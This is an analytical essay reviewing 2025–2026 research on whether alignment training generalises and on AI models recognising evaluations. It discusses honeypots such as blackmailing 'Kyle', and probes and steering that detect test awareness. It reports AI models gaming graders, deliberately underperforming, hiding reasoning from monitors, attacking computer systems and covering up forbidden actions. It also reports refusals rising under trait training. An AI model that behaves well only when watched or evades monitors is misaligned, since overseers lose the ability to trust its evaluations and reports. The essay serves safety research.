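In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied how far good behaviour generalises when training rewards it. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible risks. They generated difficult conversations in twelve areas, including health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for judging each answer.

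They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. On 53 tests built independently of the new conversations, the model trained on the traits did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

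A narrower version used only conversations about health, and it improved results on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests gave the model coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The share of problems on which it didn't cheat rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

The conversations alone don't explain the gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that seven of ten representative tests improved significantly with the original rewards, but none did when they kept the same conversations and instead rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions.

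Another possible explanation is that the new model refused more often. Refusals did rise, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Among questions that neither model refused, however, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so greater caution may explain some of the improvement but not all of it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the model had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations with users, and the model improved on 14 of these. The average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with an implied gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Perhaps the tests built from real conversations were harder to improve on, or perhaps some of the gain on the others depended on their looking like tests. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations, but the gains on real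 conversations make it unlikely that recognising artificial tests accounts for all of the improvement.

How far these tests lie outside the training distribution is also debatable. Truthfulness in a medical conversation and honesty about cheating on code look very different but may depend on the same tendency. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and regard it as a large part of their hypothesis. If good behaviour in many settings depends on a few shared traits, developers can train those traits in convenient settings. But across existing OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but far too low for a good score on one test to predict good scores on the others.

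### An effect that faded with distance

The most direct contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose good actions, and the second on a similar amount in which AIs choose bad actions. They skipped this stage for the third. The documents came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues, and included articles, lectures and film plots that also explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

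All three versions then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. None had any safety training, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of the documents. They tested the models at increasing distances from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios.** The version trained on good AIs did best, and the version trained on bad AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions taken from a textbook, which were slightly further from the training documents.
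- **Chats.** The versions trained on good and bad AIs got similar scores on most tests. Both did at least as well as the version without documents on every test.
- **Tasks in which the model acts as an agent.** Average scores for the three versions did not differ significantly. The version trained on good AIs did best on some tests and worst on another.

Strangely, training on documents about bad AIs sometimes improved behaviour. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on them scored higher than the version trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment more salient, which would help the model learn good behaviour from later training. The researchers say they have no good explanation, and that some of the effect could come from the model being more aware that it is being tested.

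Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on Anthropic's stories about good AIs with a model that skipped the stories. That comparison can't show whether the good behaviour in the stories mattered or whether stories about misbehaving AIs would also have helped. The content of documents can matter, because the two sets in the cheese experiment led to different preferences after identical fine-tuning. It would be useful to run the same kind of comparison on the honeypots.

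Anthropic's view of alignment training has also become less optimistic, at least in places. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update appeared in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

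This judgement carries some weight because it comes from a team that studies what happens inside the models and can see failures that outsiders can't. It is consistent with the claim that some training generalises well, since a method can work in a few careful experiments and still fail in many of the situations that arise when a model is widely used.

### Why the results might differ

The amount of data seems an unlikely explanation. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens might have been too few, but Anthropic saw an effect with 14 million tokens of stories, and Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents when they varied the amount of fine-tuning.

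A more plausible explanation is that the studies trained their models differently after the documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* followed the documents with fine-tuning on good behaviour, and the documents affected what the model learned from it. In its test of whether the benefits last, Anthropic followed them with reinforcement learning aimed at reducing harm. OpenAI moved directly to training on mathematics and coding, which gave its models no examples of good behaviour to interpret using the documents. If documents mainly help a model interpret later alignment training, they would have little effect in that set-up.

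This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also reduced blackmail by training a model on documents and then on only a small amount of general chat data. But that chat data came from a production Claude model and probably contained many examples of good behaviour, even if it wasn't chosen for that purpose.

Many of Anthropic's documents were about Claude, and the researchers then trained and tested the model as Claude. OpenAI's documents described various fictional AIs, so its model had less reason to connect them with itself. The higher rate of misbehaviour under other names suggests that this connection matters. However, some of Anthropic's stories were about AI in general and still helped.

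The choice of tests may explain some of the apparent disagreement. Anthropic's main figures for documents come from honeypots, especially blackmail. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's version trained on documents about good AIs clearly beat the version trained on documents about bad ones, and both did substantially better than the version without documents. If OpenAI had reported only that test, the two companies' results would seem to agree. Anthropic did find improvements on broader assessments too, but Jagadeesh and colleagues measured low correlations between alignment tests, so different sets of tests could easily lead to different conclusions.

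The study of beneficial traits differs more fundamentally because it rewarded the model's own answers and mixed this training into the rest of reinforcement learning. No long stage of unrelated training followed that could weaken the effect. That might explain why one OpenAI study found broad gains while another found almost none, although the models and data also differed. A good next experiment would give OpenAI's three models the same modest amount of alignment training after training on the documents, then check whether the gap between them reappears on the agent tests.

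None of the methods removes incentives to misbehave that come from other parts of training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect theirs to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. Much of training now uses automatically scored tasks, so such incentives could be one reason improvements in character don't carry over to long technical tasks.

### Whether to train on the highest-stakes decisions

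These results are relevant to a dispute over how broad alignment training should be. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including the decisions that matter most, such as how to respond to a convincing argument that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. Developers would generate many such scenarios with varied details, but most training would still cover ordinary uses.

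The post uses a network that learns to recognise forks to illustrate the case for training on test-like scenarios. If its training includes forks with three, four and five tines, a new design with four tines is only slightly unfamiliar. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from the training examples. Training a model on chats and expecting it to handle real power would be like training on the ordinary forks and testing on the wooden one, so it seems safer to include some of the difficult cases in training.

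A commenter replied that Anthropic had apparently tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it had increased evaluation awareness. The commenter thought finding a suitable held-out test was "the whole hard part". The post's author conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired. The author called this really bad news for alignment, because the alternative of leaving important cases out of training and hoping that unimportant ones will cover them is not a great strategy either.

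The author suspected that the examples were too few and too similar in form. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of test-like scenarios, so a lack of variety seems the more likely problem. Their scenarios shared a recognisable structure, in which an AI had a strong goal and a convenient unethical way to reach it. A model could learn to be careful whenever it sees that structure. The author similarly argues that training might strengthen honesty only when someone can tell whether the model is lying.

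More variety may not fix this, because a scenario about seizing power is strange whatever its details. Another commenter asked whether any example far outside normal use will look fake to the model. If so, adding more of these examples trains the model on a wider range of decisions, but it can still recognise them all as fake.

There is also some evidence that training against tests can work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

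These agents optimised several benchmarks at once, and the problems were well defined. A method that reduces deception on several different tests has a fair chance of reducing it on another. That requires less generalisation than going from refusing to blackmail Kyle to behaving well in general, so the results are compatible with Anthropic's. But they are evidence against a rule that developers should never train on anything resembling their tests.

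Developers may be able to broaden training without staging the most dramatic decisions. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary conversations containing harmful requests. This changed the setting but not the decision the model faced, since it never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same. The model still improved somewhat faster on the honeypots than it did when trained on the plain conversations.

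The advice data did the opposite, raising questions about oversight and whether ends justify means in an ordinary setting. On present evidence, combining these two kinds of data seems better than training on more honeypots, because it covers many of the same issues and keeps the honeypots out of training. The honeypots are still not a fully independent test, however, because Kutasov and colleagues used honeypot scores to compare many versions of their datasets. Those scores therefore partly shaped even the advice data, which was meant to be far from the test.

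## Models that recognise a test

A honeypot score is evidence about a model only if the model behaves in a staged scenario roughly as it would in a real one. A model that recognises the test may behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because it mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

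It is less clear how much recognising a test usually distorts a model's score. In one well-studied model, it seems to account for part of a very good result. In another, stated awareness of being tested rose tenfold during training, but behaviour did not improve.

### Four things that "awareness" can mean

In the scenario where a model handles a company's email and could blackmail Kyle, four things might be true of the model, and none of them guarantees the others.

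- It represents the scenario as a test, meaning that its internal activity differs in some consistent way from its activity on ordinary email.
- It says so, for instance by writing "this looks like a test" in its reasoning.
- It acts on this, by declining to blackmail Kyle when it would otherwise have gone ahead.
- It is right. A model can also take a test for real work, or real work for a test.

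Researchers use a probe to look for an internal representation of how test-like a text is. A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and uses it as a score for how test-like the text is. Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

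Researchers measure stated awareness by having a second language model read the reasoning and flag any mention of tests. This is easy to do, but it misses any awareness that the tested model leaves out of its reasoning.

Researchers use steering to check whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They push the model's activations towards or away from the probe's direction while it answers, and see whether the answer changes. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the push can also disturb other processing the model needs.

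Accuracy is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, then check its answers against the known origins. But asking the model suggests that a transcript might be a test, so a correct answer does not show that the model would have considered this unprompted.

### What open models show

Heidari and colleagues compared several of these measures on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts in which the model is talking to either "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". At its best layer, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

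Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject, so some of this may have little to do with awareness. In the largest model, the probe's score at the end of the prompt was well above chance only in the earliest layers, which suggests a reaction to wording. (Averaging over the whole prompt did bring back a signal in the middle layers.)

Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and at most 0.2% mentioned a test explicitly. The probe did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, roughly what a random direction gives.

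They also compared versions of the Olmo models from successive stages of training. The models already distinguished tests from real use after pretraining, and fine-tuning on sample answers made the distinction clearer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with any sign of stated awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after fine-tuning, and to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

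How models recognise a test seems to depend on their size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small open models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about formatting (such as multiple-choice options) or artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion, these made up about 60%, and about 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

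This makes tests harder to disguise. Rewriting the prompts changed the models' classification from "test" to "real use" 48% of the time on average, steering did so 27% of the time, and both together did so about 70% of the time. These figures don't measure how the models behaved.

Checking a probe is difficult mainly because nobody knows whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model whose output shows whether it has. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI systems that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

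The finished model added § to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It did so for only 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but telling the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated raised this to 94%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. The symbol therefore tracked something about tests, but mostly exam-like ones.

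Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations earlier in the response. A probe built from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used had a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The best of ten probes reached 0.661, and two more elaborate methods reached 0.717 and 0.632.

Steering along the 16-pair direction nevertheless raised the use of § on HarmBench from 5% to 41%. A direction can therefore affect how a model responds to tests even if it is almost useless for detecting when the model has recognised one.

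These results come from a single model trained in one way. The model also almost never used the symbol in tasks with tools, even when the prompt called the task an evaluation, so the results are weak evidence about honeypots like the one with Kyle.

### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of scenarios when it takes them for real. It recognises a share $r$ of tests, and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

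$$m(1-r).$$

If a model would misbehave 8% of the time but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, it misbehaves in only 0.8% of tests on average. In a run of 100 tests, there is about a 45% chance that it never misbehaves, compared with a chance of about one in 4,000 if it recognised none of them.

The formula makes several assumptions, so the real distortion can be smaller or larger. For example, recognising a test might prevent only a share $k$ of the misbehaviour, in which case the measured rate is $m(1-kr)$. With $k = 0.1$, the same model would score 7.3%, close to its true rate.

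The formula also assumes that a model is no better at recognising the tests most likely to make it misbehave. Suppose half the scenarios are blatant and would lead to misbehaviour 15% of the time, and the other half are subtle and would do so 1% of the time. The average is again 8%. If the model recognises all the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones, the formula predicts a measured rate of 4%, but the actual measured rate is 0.5%.

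The formula also assumes that the model never suspects a test in real use. If it wrongly suspects one in a share $f$ of real situations, and behaves well in those too, its real rate of misbehaviour is $m(1-f)$. The test is then misleading only to the extent that $r$ differs from $f$. A model that suspected a test 90% of the time, both in tests and in real use, would have an accurate score, although its good behaviour in real use would depend on a false belief.

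How often a model says it is being tested gives only a rough lower limit for $r$. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker considers a model that mentions being tested in 20% of results and asks how far anyone can trust the other 80%.

### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its honeypots, and the model mentioned being tested far more often than its predecessors. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes results from two outside groups. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version brought up being in an evaluation unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1.

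When AISI asked the model to distinguish tests from real use, however, it did about as well as earlier models. It seems to have become more likely to mention tests without getting better at recognising them.

The model took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 runs of the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. Apollo Research saw no strategic deception in its own tests, where comparison models had rates of up to 12%, but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

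Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests to find out how much of this depended on it. The researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to tests, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", and pushed the model's activations away from each in turn.

| | Stated awareness before suppression | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
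| 100 synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Framing someone for a crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often on the synthetic honeypots. Steering the model equally strongly along ten random directions led to no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the increase in misbehaviour wasn't just due to general damage to the model.

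The 8% or 9% that people often quote as the rate of misbehaviour hidden by test awareness is the highest result from 14 directions. Most of the directions gave between 0% and 5%, so luck may have raised the figure. The true rate could also be higher, because suppression may have been incomplete. Anthropic can't rule out that some directions mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, although nothing in how the researchers chose them suggests this.

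One example suggests that the model recognised a test without saying so. In a scenario where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct, the model normally refused and never mentioned a test. With a test-related direction suppressed, it deleted the files. But it also didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, so the steering may simply have made it less thoughtful.

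A milder intervention had a smaller effect. When Anthropic filtered implausible messages out of its automated audits, awareness of being tested fell by about 25% and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%.

These results suggest that recognition contributed to the perfect score but did not fully explain it. Even with recognition suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far less than Sonnet 4 on the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so later training had probably improved the model in other ways too. Anthropic adds that the results could occur without strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles.

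### Did training on alignment tests cause it?

Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt argue that Sonnet 4.5 scored better partly because it noticed when it was being tested, and that training on alignment tests seems to have caused this awareness. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in the model's system card that the increase in awareness is probably related to broader safety training on behaviour similar to some of what the tests cover.

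Changes inside the model fit this explanation. Anthropic compared an early version from this stage of training with the final one. On the synthetic honeypots, which closely resembled the training scenarios, the internal feature for fake or suspicious content increased most in activity. On ordinary pretraining documents, internal features hardly changed. During training, too, comments about tests came largely from high-stakes alignment scenarios in which the model acted as an agent.

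The evidence is indirect because Anthropic has not published a comparison with a version of Sonnet 4.5 trained without those scenarios. The results across tests are also mixed. The model mentioned tests in over 80% of the honeypots most like its training and in only 10% of the framing scenarios, as Pan and Greenblatt would expect. But it also mentioned them in all 50 sabotage scenarios, which Anthropic doesn't describe as especially close to the training data.

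A model can become more aware of being tested without training on alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI measured a rise from 2% to 20.6% in how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, said it was being tested, during capabilities training that included no alignment scenarios. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not just started saying this everywhere.

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. It covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested, trained or used. For example, a model might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch a violation, which would be a worrying reason in any setting. Metagaming increased on tests of capability as well as alignment. In one scenario it became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same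 length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

Incentives affected how often the model referred to evaluation. In one test, these references increased over training when the prompt said that scoring too high on a set of questions would prevent the model's deployment, but not when it said that scoring too low would. Both prompts stated that this was an evaluation.

The model differs most from Sonnet 4.5 in how it behaves. In a scenario about lying to a safety board, it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start. In many of the other alignment scenarios, its misbehaviour stayed high or increased.

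Recognising a test helps a model pass only if it also knows what the test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that correctly concludes it is in an alignment test but wrongly assumes that the test rewards following every instruction. Training on alignment tests could teach a model what they reward, since it learns which answers earn approval. That would explain how awareness could accompany better scores in Sonnet 4.5 and unchanged scores in o3. However, no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of training in the same model.

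Metagaming was rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and 0.03% of responses in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures come from different models, and neither is directly comparable with the o3 results. But they suggest that models state suspicion much less often in real use than in alignment tests, so cases where a model wrongly suspects a test in real use are unlikely to cancel out the effect of suspicion on scores.

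### How much behaviour depends on awareness

Some researchers have found almost no effect. As Donnelly and colleagues report, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements about being in a test to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers. In the formula, $k$ would be close to zero for these models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also found no sign of a problem in two small models fine-tuned on harmful advice, whose answers changed as much on the most test-like questions as on the others.

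Other results link awareness of being tested to safer behaviour. According to the summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and inserting awareness reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that models that state their awareness often behave more safely.

Part of the disagreement may be about what these experiments change. Deleting the sentence "this is probably a test" from the reasoning doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it. If the model still represents the scenario as a test, its answer may stay the same for that reason. A small effect from editing the text could therefore mean either that awareness hardly matters or only that the written sentence hardly matters. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 come closer to testing recognition, but they have the problems already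 described.

Models may also differ from one another. Kaplan cites a study by Nayan and colleagues (2026), which found that models' skill at spotting tests varied separately from their tendency to act on what they spotted and from their ability to control it. A result from small open models may therefore be a poor guide to o3 or Claude.

Knowledge about evaluations may affect a model's behaviour even when the model never mentions them. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) report that models that learn during training how evaluations are designed get safer scores on them. This could be good news if the knowledge makes models more careful in general. But a model tuned to the test would get the same safer scores, so the result needs to be compared with behaviour in situations that don't look like tests. Models can also pick up such knowledge from ordinary pretraining, because papers and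 posts about evaluations are available online.

The formula can help judge whether awareness could explain an improvement. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns to reason about written rules before acting. The method made o3 and o4-mini about 30 times less likely to scheme (work covertly against their developers' wishes), but their awareness also increased during the training.

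If recognition alone produced a 30-fold fall, the share of tests that the models failed to recognise would also have to fall 30-fold, for example from 90% to 3%. A moderate increase in awareness could produce a 30-fold fall only if the models mainly recognised the most tempting tests. So the training probably had a real effect, although the published reduction may overstate it.

### The models of 2026

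Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of why it is not very reassuring when a model rarely says it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that AISI compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in two ways.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 seemed the less aware of the two models from its spontaneous comments, but when AISI asked it directly, it recognised tests almost four times as often. It may have worked out the answer only after being asked, but the drop in spontaneous comments clearly did not come from a weaker ability to recognise tests.

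OpenAI's own tests found more stated metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, according to the crypto news site Forkast. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI emphasised a honeypot built from difficult security problems. A secret string proves success on these problems, and the researchers hid a second copy of it in the surrounding test software, where the model could take it by cheating. Astra never tried to take this copy, whereas Sol tried most of the time.

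The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived, and that in half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. This weakens the result, but Astra didn't cheat in the other half either. Test recognition could explain the whole result only if it also affected Astra's behaviour in runs where Astra wrote nothing about grading. After publication, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on awareness.

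OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation. It also reports that the model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

AISI's tests suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record in general. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Models can now solve harder problems without showing any working, and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

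A capable model could probably recognise a test without writing down its reasoning. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without writing down any steps. The previous best was on problems that would take the student about six minutes. Noticing that a scenario looks staged is probably much easier than solving such problems.

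### Why a penalty may only hide awareness

Penalising a model in training whenever it writes that it is in a test may teach it to stop mentioning tests rather than to stop recognising them. The penalty depends only on what the model writes, so either change would avoid it. Not mentioning the test looks like the smaller change, because recognising a test draws on the same understanding of context that the model needs for its ordinary work.

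Baker and colleagues (2025) tried a penalty of this kind on misbehaviour. According to Kaplan, they penalised a model during training whenever a second model, reading its reasoning, caught it misbehaving. The model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI warn that training against metagaming could fail in the same way. Penalising a model based on its written reasoning or a probe may only make it better at avoiding detection. Developers would then need another trusted measure to tell whether the metagaming had stopped or just become harder to detect.

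Baker and colleagues studied misbehaviour. The model that adds § to its answers is a more direct example of test recognition. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, 44.5% of the original model's answers included a remark that the question was from a test. After training to suppress such remarks, only 11.0% did, but 63.2% contained the symbol. This shows that training can remove most of the remarks and leave the recognition in place. It doesn't show what an ordinary penalty would do, because Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained the model to keep signalling what it had recognised.

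The same uncertainty arises when developers train for good behaviour without penalising the reasoning. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model now has better reasons for behaving well or has learned what the scenario rewards and stopped writing about it.

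In other scenarios, metagaming remained visible after the same training. When the model faced an impossible coding task, the rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the questions where a high score would prevent deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. While models still make statements that reveal metagaming, OpenAI is using them to check new methods of detecting it.

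## Whether preparing for shift teaches robustness or recognition

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it must have learned to do so somewhere. Preparing models for distribution shift may be part of the cause. Developers train a model on many different situations so that it can cope with new ones, but this may also teach it to identify which situation it is in and behave accordingly.

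1. Training on varied settings rewards a model for working out which setting it is in.
2. Training settings differ detectably from real use.
3. Different settings reward different behaviour.
4. So training may reward recognising settings instead of behaving well in all of them.

The argument for this conclusion depends heavily on whether the rewards differ, as a small example shows. Variety and detectable differences are not enough to reach it.

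### When recognition pays

Suppose two graders each score half of a model's training tasks. Honest attempts average 0.8 with either grader, because some of them fail. The model can also take a shortcut, such as faking a result. One grader never notices shortcuts and gives them 1, while the other always notices them and gives them 0.

| Policy | Careless grader | Careful grader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
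| Always honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch by grader | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Switching between honest work and shortcuts depending on the grader earns the most, so training favours a model that can tell the graders apart. If the developers fix the careless grader so that shortcuts earn 0 there too, honest work becomes the best choice under both graders, and the model no longer benefits from telling them apart.

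Recognising the setting therefore helps a model earn reward only when settings it can tell apart reward different behaviour. Scattering the coins in CoinRun varied the levels, but going to the coin earned the same reward in all of them. Adapting to a person's handwriting does require the model to recognise the writer, because the correct reading of a character can depend on who wrote it. Evaluation-Conditioned Training deliberately rewards different answers under different labels.

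The model also has to be fairly good at recognising the grader. If it identifies the grader correctly with probability $a$, switching earns $0.4 + 0.5a$ on average, which beats constant honesty only when $a$ is above 80%. If the careless grader catches more than a fifth of shortcuts, shortcuts there earn less on average than honest work. Developers could remove the incentive to switch by disguising the settings or by improving the graders. Better graders are probably the safer choice, since models are getting better at telling settings apart.

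Even with perfect graders, a model that is honest under both but takes shortcuts everywhere else earns 0.8, the same training score as a model that is honest everywhere. Something other than reward therefore has to determine which of the two the developers get.

### Different behaviour for different settings

Language models need to behave differently in different settings, often for good reasons, such as answering a programming question with code and a distressed user with sympathy. Imperfect grading adds bad reasons to do so, because cheating may be rewarded in some settings and not in others.

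*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model learns when its training data show good conduct in one setting and bad conduct in another. It builds on emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user might also praise Nazis. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones had seemed to prevent this wider misbehaviour.

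In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish. The fish recipes all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions, including one about how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

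Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chats produced a stronger result. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding data, raised the figure to 22.3%.

These models learned to behave differently in different settings, although from sample answers rather than rewards. The good examples limited where the bad behaviour appeared but didn't remove it. This is good evidence that training on a mixture can produce conditional behaviour, but the training data were deliberately harmful and the fine-tuning was brief, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

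### Accidental cues

Features the developers did not have in mind can trigger a behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to patterns in separate datasets.

- **Formal words.** The model sometimes wrote code when a user asked a non-coding question in formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of these uses come from a single coding dataset.
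- **Mathematical formatting.** In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Most of the dataset's answers use a Python algebra tool that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to other problems, without changing their content, made the model use the tool 50% more often. It invented the tool's output, and its accuracy fell.
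- **Questions about inventions.** About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

In the last case, Murray and colleagues tested the cause by training models on different versions of the data. Removing the rejections or adding questions with true claims made the model less likely to deny true facts. Reinforcement learning did not reliably fix such problems, since the LaTeX problem remained after later training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics.

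The researchers also searched for misplaced behaviours in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and found some in each. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The search was designed to find failures, so it can't show how common they are in normal use.

Sentence structure can be a cue too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, giving each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject area. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. The model evidently relied more on the pattern than on the sentence's meaning.

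The smallest model had a similar drop, from 93% to 42%, so increasing model size did not solve the problem. But the training data tied patterns to subjects far more neatly than real text does. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the effect in published models. That evidence is weaker, because they had to infer which patterns belonged to which tasks from how well the models performed on them.

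None of these models had to recognise a test, but the same process could teach a model to behave carefully when it sees the structure that staged safety scenarios share, much as "elucidate" triggers code. The model could learn this without any concept of being tested and without metagaming.

### What models retain about their training

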